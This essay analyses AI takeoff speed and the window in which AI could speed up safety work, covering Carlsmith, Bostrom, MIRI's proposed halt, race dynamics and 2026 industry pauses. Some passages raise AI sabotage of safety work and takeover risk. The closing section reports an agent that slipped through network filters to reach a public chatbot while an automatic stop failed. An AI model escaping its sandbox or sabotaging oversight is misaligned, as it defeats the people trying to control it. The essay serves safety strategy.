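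Carlsmith calls the region above the limit the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. AI can still help with safety there, but only if its motives are trustworthy. One commenter noticed that nearly all the current uses Carlsmith lists under alignment restrict what AI can do, and hardly any shape its motives. Developers could therefore do very well inside the sweet spot and still be unprepared for the spicy zone.

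There may be no sweet spot. One of the main objections, which Carlsmith calls "dangerous rogue options," is that an AI with enough ability and access to be really useful would also be able to take over, so people would have to align it before using it. Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts is similar. How strong the objection is depends on the job. An AI that writes proofs for a program to check needs access to very little, while one that directs cyberattacks on illegal AI projects needs much the same skills and access as an AI that is trying to seize power.

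Alternatively, AI may pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to benefit. People may also fail to get useful work from capable systems, because they can't judge the work or because the systems sabotage it. They may not realise when AI enters or leaves the sweet spot. Even a company looking for the boundary may notice it late, as Anthropic may have done with its early warning threshold for automated research.

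John Wentworth criticised the whole framework in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He thinks its categories describe how people currently argue about AI better than they describe how AI might fail. He accepts a single scale of capability as a simplification but asks whose safe level the framework refers to, since humanity's survival depends on every developer. He also asks who evaluates the risk and why the people in charge would act on it. Carlsmith conceded that he might be too attached to the existing debate, but said he had named several of these complications in an earlier essay and preferred a simpler framework.

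Wentworth's question about whose level counts matters for timing. A company with good monitoring might be in the sweet spot while a competitor with an equally capable model and poor security is already past it. For the world as a whole, the window closes when the least careful developer moves past the sweet spot.

### How long the window lasts

Suppose AI would take 12 months to pass through the sweet spot at the old pace of progress, and that making the next stage safe would take people 24 months without AI. If progress becomes *s* times as fast, the window lasts 12/*s* months, and AI has to multiply the pace of safety work by

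*m* = 24 / (12/*s*) = 2*s*

At the old pace, AI has to make safety work 2 times as fast. At twice the old pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, the window lasts 6 months and AI has to make safety work 4 times as fast. At ten times the old pace, the window lasts about 5 weeks and AI has to make safety work 20 times as fast.

Speed alone is not the problem here. If AI sped up safety work exactly as much as capability research, developers would finish half of the necessary work at any speed. A fast takeoff is worse because AI barely speeds up some of the steps. If those steps take *f* months and have to follow the rest of the work, then

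*m* = (24 − *f*) / (12/*s* − *f*)

and no amount of AI help is enough once *f* is as long as the window.

| Pace of AI progress | Window | Multiplier if AI can speed up everything | With 1 month of fixed steps | With 3 months of fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Ten times as fast | about 5 weeks | 20 | 115 | impossible |

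If the fixed steps can run alongside the research, the figure falls from 115 to about 19, but three months of fixed steps still don't fit into five weeks.

Three months is a short time to test and install patches in hospitals and factories, or to pass a law. AI can draft a law in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it and a regulator has to hire staff. Trust also takes time to build, because a government is unlikely to rely on an AI inspector before seeing it work, or on a rival's promise before seeing the rival keep it.

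The 12 and 24 months are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Cutting the fixed steps from three months to one hardly changes how much AI has to contribute in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it can determine whether success is possible. People who expect a fast takeoff should therefore put much of their effort into finishing these steps early, even where research seems more urgent.

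### Fast and slow takeoff compared

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| What must be ready beforehand | Secure data centres, working monitors, automatic updates, legal emergency powers, and agreed rules for stopping | Basic monitoring and legal powers, which people can improve as they learn |
| Who can act | AI companies and the few officials who already have authority over them | Also legislatures, courts, treaty partners and the owners of vulnerable systems |
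| Defenders' head start | Probably weeks or a few months | Several months, perhaps years |
| Warning signs | Mostly measurements inside AI companies, with little time to check them | Also accidents, misuse and economic changes that outsiders can see |
| Protective uses that still work | Filters, automatic monitoring, machine-checked proofs, patches that install themselves, and alignment research with quick tests | All of these, plus patching of slow-moving systems, treaty verification and research that needs long experiments |

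The length of the head start is hard to predict because faster progress helps followers catch up but may also help a leader with secret methods pull further ahead. If that leader also keeps its best system to itself, outside defenders gain nothing from the longer lead.

The table assumes continuous progress. After a sudden jump, even the uses listed for a fast takeoff might fail, because developers would have tested their filters and monitors only on much weaker systems.

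### Whether slow is safer

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which tries to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy from outside, gives the usual reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Society has time to respond, developers can coordinate once the danger is clear, and each generation of AI can help align the next if the difference between them is small. The essay concedes that a slow takeoff probably involves more developers and spreads powerful models more widely.

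That concession could outweigh the benefits. Suppose a fast takeoff involves five projects, each with a 5% risk of catastrophe, which leaves a 77% chance of surviving them all. If a slow takeoff involves forty projects, it is safer only if the average risk per project falls below about 0.64%, nearly eight times lower. Careful developers might manage that with more time. But if four careless ones stayed at 5%, the other 36 would have to average about 0.14%.

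The essay replies that if the takeoff comes soon, the leaders will still be a few Western companies that can coordinate with each other. This reply is weaker in 2026 because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. A slow takeoff can also lead to complacency, since years of harmless progress make warnings sound exaggerated and leave businesses dependent on AI. If institutions use the extra time, a slow takeoff still seems safer overall, because most of the protections in the table need time.

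A stranger argument in the essay is that developers should move faster now to have more time later. If they pause, computing power and ideas may build up unused (an "overhang"), and AI might leap forward when development resumes. Time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems and governments can respond to real ones.

One commenter on the essay guesses that pausing for six months now would leave three fewer months during the takeoff. On that estimate, pausing is worthwhile unless a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months today. Another commenter thinks that for alignment research, a month during the takeoff is worth ten months today. Both numbers are guesses, and a third commenter objects that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries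 to use up an overhang is certain to lose time now, and the takeoff may not be any slower as a result.

### When to slow down

Carlsmith suggests that if the political will to slow AI development is limited, it may be best to save it for the sweet spot, and the window model supports this. At ten times the old pace of development, a one-year pause inside the sweet spot would extend the window from 1.2 months to 13.2 and reduce the necessary multiplier from 20 to 1.8. A one-year pause before the window opened would let people complete 12 months of the safety work themselves, but AI would still have to do the rest at ten times human pace. By the time of a pause after the sweet spot, AI systems might be able to overpower humanity.

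Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument decisive, because slowing down early may make people more willing to do it again. Early efforts give governments practice, build coalitions and fund inspection equipment. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment, since racing creates momentum to continue. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is some evidence for that distrust.

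Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something else. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 if it reduces death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. If *x* is the risk that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

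(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting can be better still if the risk is falling. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, another year's delay is worthwhile if

fall in *x* over the year > *h* × (1 − *x*)

where *h* is the yearly chance of dying from other causes. With a 20% risk from AI and Bostrom's value for *h* of 2.5%, the risk has to fall by at least 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

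Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the first system of this kind exists, when researchers can study it directly. Very rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. He therefore often recommends a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is also best to build that first system sooner than developers otherwise would. That advice depends on a pause afterwards. If competition prevents it, the system arrives sooner but the safety gains from pausing are lost.

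Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours longer delays in a later essay on capability restraint. He thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Using that rate lowers the fall in AI risk needed to justify delay to 0.6 percentage points. If the aim is to protect civilisation as a whole, he instead uses the risk of existential catastrophes other than AI, which he puts at 0.1% a year, and the fall needed is only 0.08 points. He concludes that at least a few years' delay would probably be worthwhile if the world could coordinate perfectly.

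Much of this disagreement is ethical. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, while Carlsmith gives future generations great weight. But Carlsmith accepts Bostrom's point that delay has downsides. He criticises advocates of a pause who demand near-certainty before development resumes, even if safety is improving only slowly by then.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to secret or military projects. The authorities that enforce a pause may become oppressive, and a short moratorium may turn into a permanent ban. These dangers are much greater for a worldwide halt than for one company's decision to delay a training run.

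### The case for a halt first

MIRI's governance researchers would halt development of the most advanced AI well before the sweet spot. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments would use it to enforce the halt, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely. If aligning a powerful AI takes decades, a sweet spot that lasts months is of little use.

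Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. They consider the risk of losing control high both under light regulation and in an American national project that races for dominance. They rate it as medium if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low under a halt. They also rate the halt's risks of misuse and war as low, but its risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. These ratings are judgements, and the low ones assume that governments can make the halt work, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult.

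Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. He uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, if the leading project stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take from 17 to 47 months. A halt would probably slow research by limiting experiments, but AI researchers could speed it up again. If they doubled the pace, the same project would need just over a year.

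Chips are easier to monitor than research on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control computing power well enough to be reasonably confident of a pause lasting at least a few years. Ensuring that nobody anywhere was improving algorithms would take surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

A pause of a few years would suit alignment research, especially with AI's help, better than it would suit MIRI's preferred plan of enhancing human intelligence. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because people would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced researchers and wait for them to do the work. Copying human brains into computers could produce faster researchers, but he thinks that technology is also far away.

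If safety research continues during the pause, someone has to decide which experiments are safe and when the next stage of development may begin. Within one country, a regulator could examine each company's evidence without building AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. In a joint pause by the United States and China, the examiners might pass one side's secrets to the other, and a secret project could use them to catch up sooner. A total halt only postpones this problem until somebody wants to restart.

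Despite these disagreements, both sides want governments to be able to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt", which doesn't require agreement now that a halt is necessary. Carlsmith likewise supports "building the brakes". Most of the work of creating that ability is slow and political, so in a fast takeoff it would have to be largely complete before the danger became obvious.

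### Whether anyone would brake

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly.

Suppose that, if the world survives, each country values leading it at 100, sharing it at 75 and having its rival lead it at 50. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly too is worth 67.5 (90% of 75), while rushing is worth only 50. If the rival rushes, going slowly is worth 20, while rushing with an even chance of winning is worth 35. So each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and good evidence that the other side is going slowly can be enough to keep both sides slow. That evidence isn't enough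 if one side doesn't believe in the risk, and Karnofsky complained that much of the industry didn't.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, but their statement did not commit anyone to doing so.

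OpenAI slowed down in August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. As OpenAI moved its work to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research. This was a small version of what Carlsmith recommends, which is to pause capability work while safety work continues.

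The pause also had clear limits. OpenAI didn't answer Reuters' question about when the two weeks had begun (Business Standard, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*), so outsiders couldn't judge how much it had delayed. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

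The September pause tested OpenAI's ability to halt its own AI work. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

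But the automatic stop had failed, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff ended the run two and a half hours after getting the alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss one of the most serious alerts within 30 minutes. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's November statement *Managing frontier AI risk* says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

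These pauses are evidence that a company can slow down under competition, but weaker evidence that one would slow down for long enough. Both followed incidents, and the stoppages with known lengths lasted about two weeks or less. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said on X that companies need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which is a better measure than a pause's length. Two weeks may be ample for repairing a network filter but far too short for aligning a more capable model.

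Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow the race alone. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* warns that if nobody prepares for such cooperation, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. A fast takeoff makes this preparation more urgent, because AI can do little to speed up negotiations between rivals who don't trust each other.
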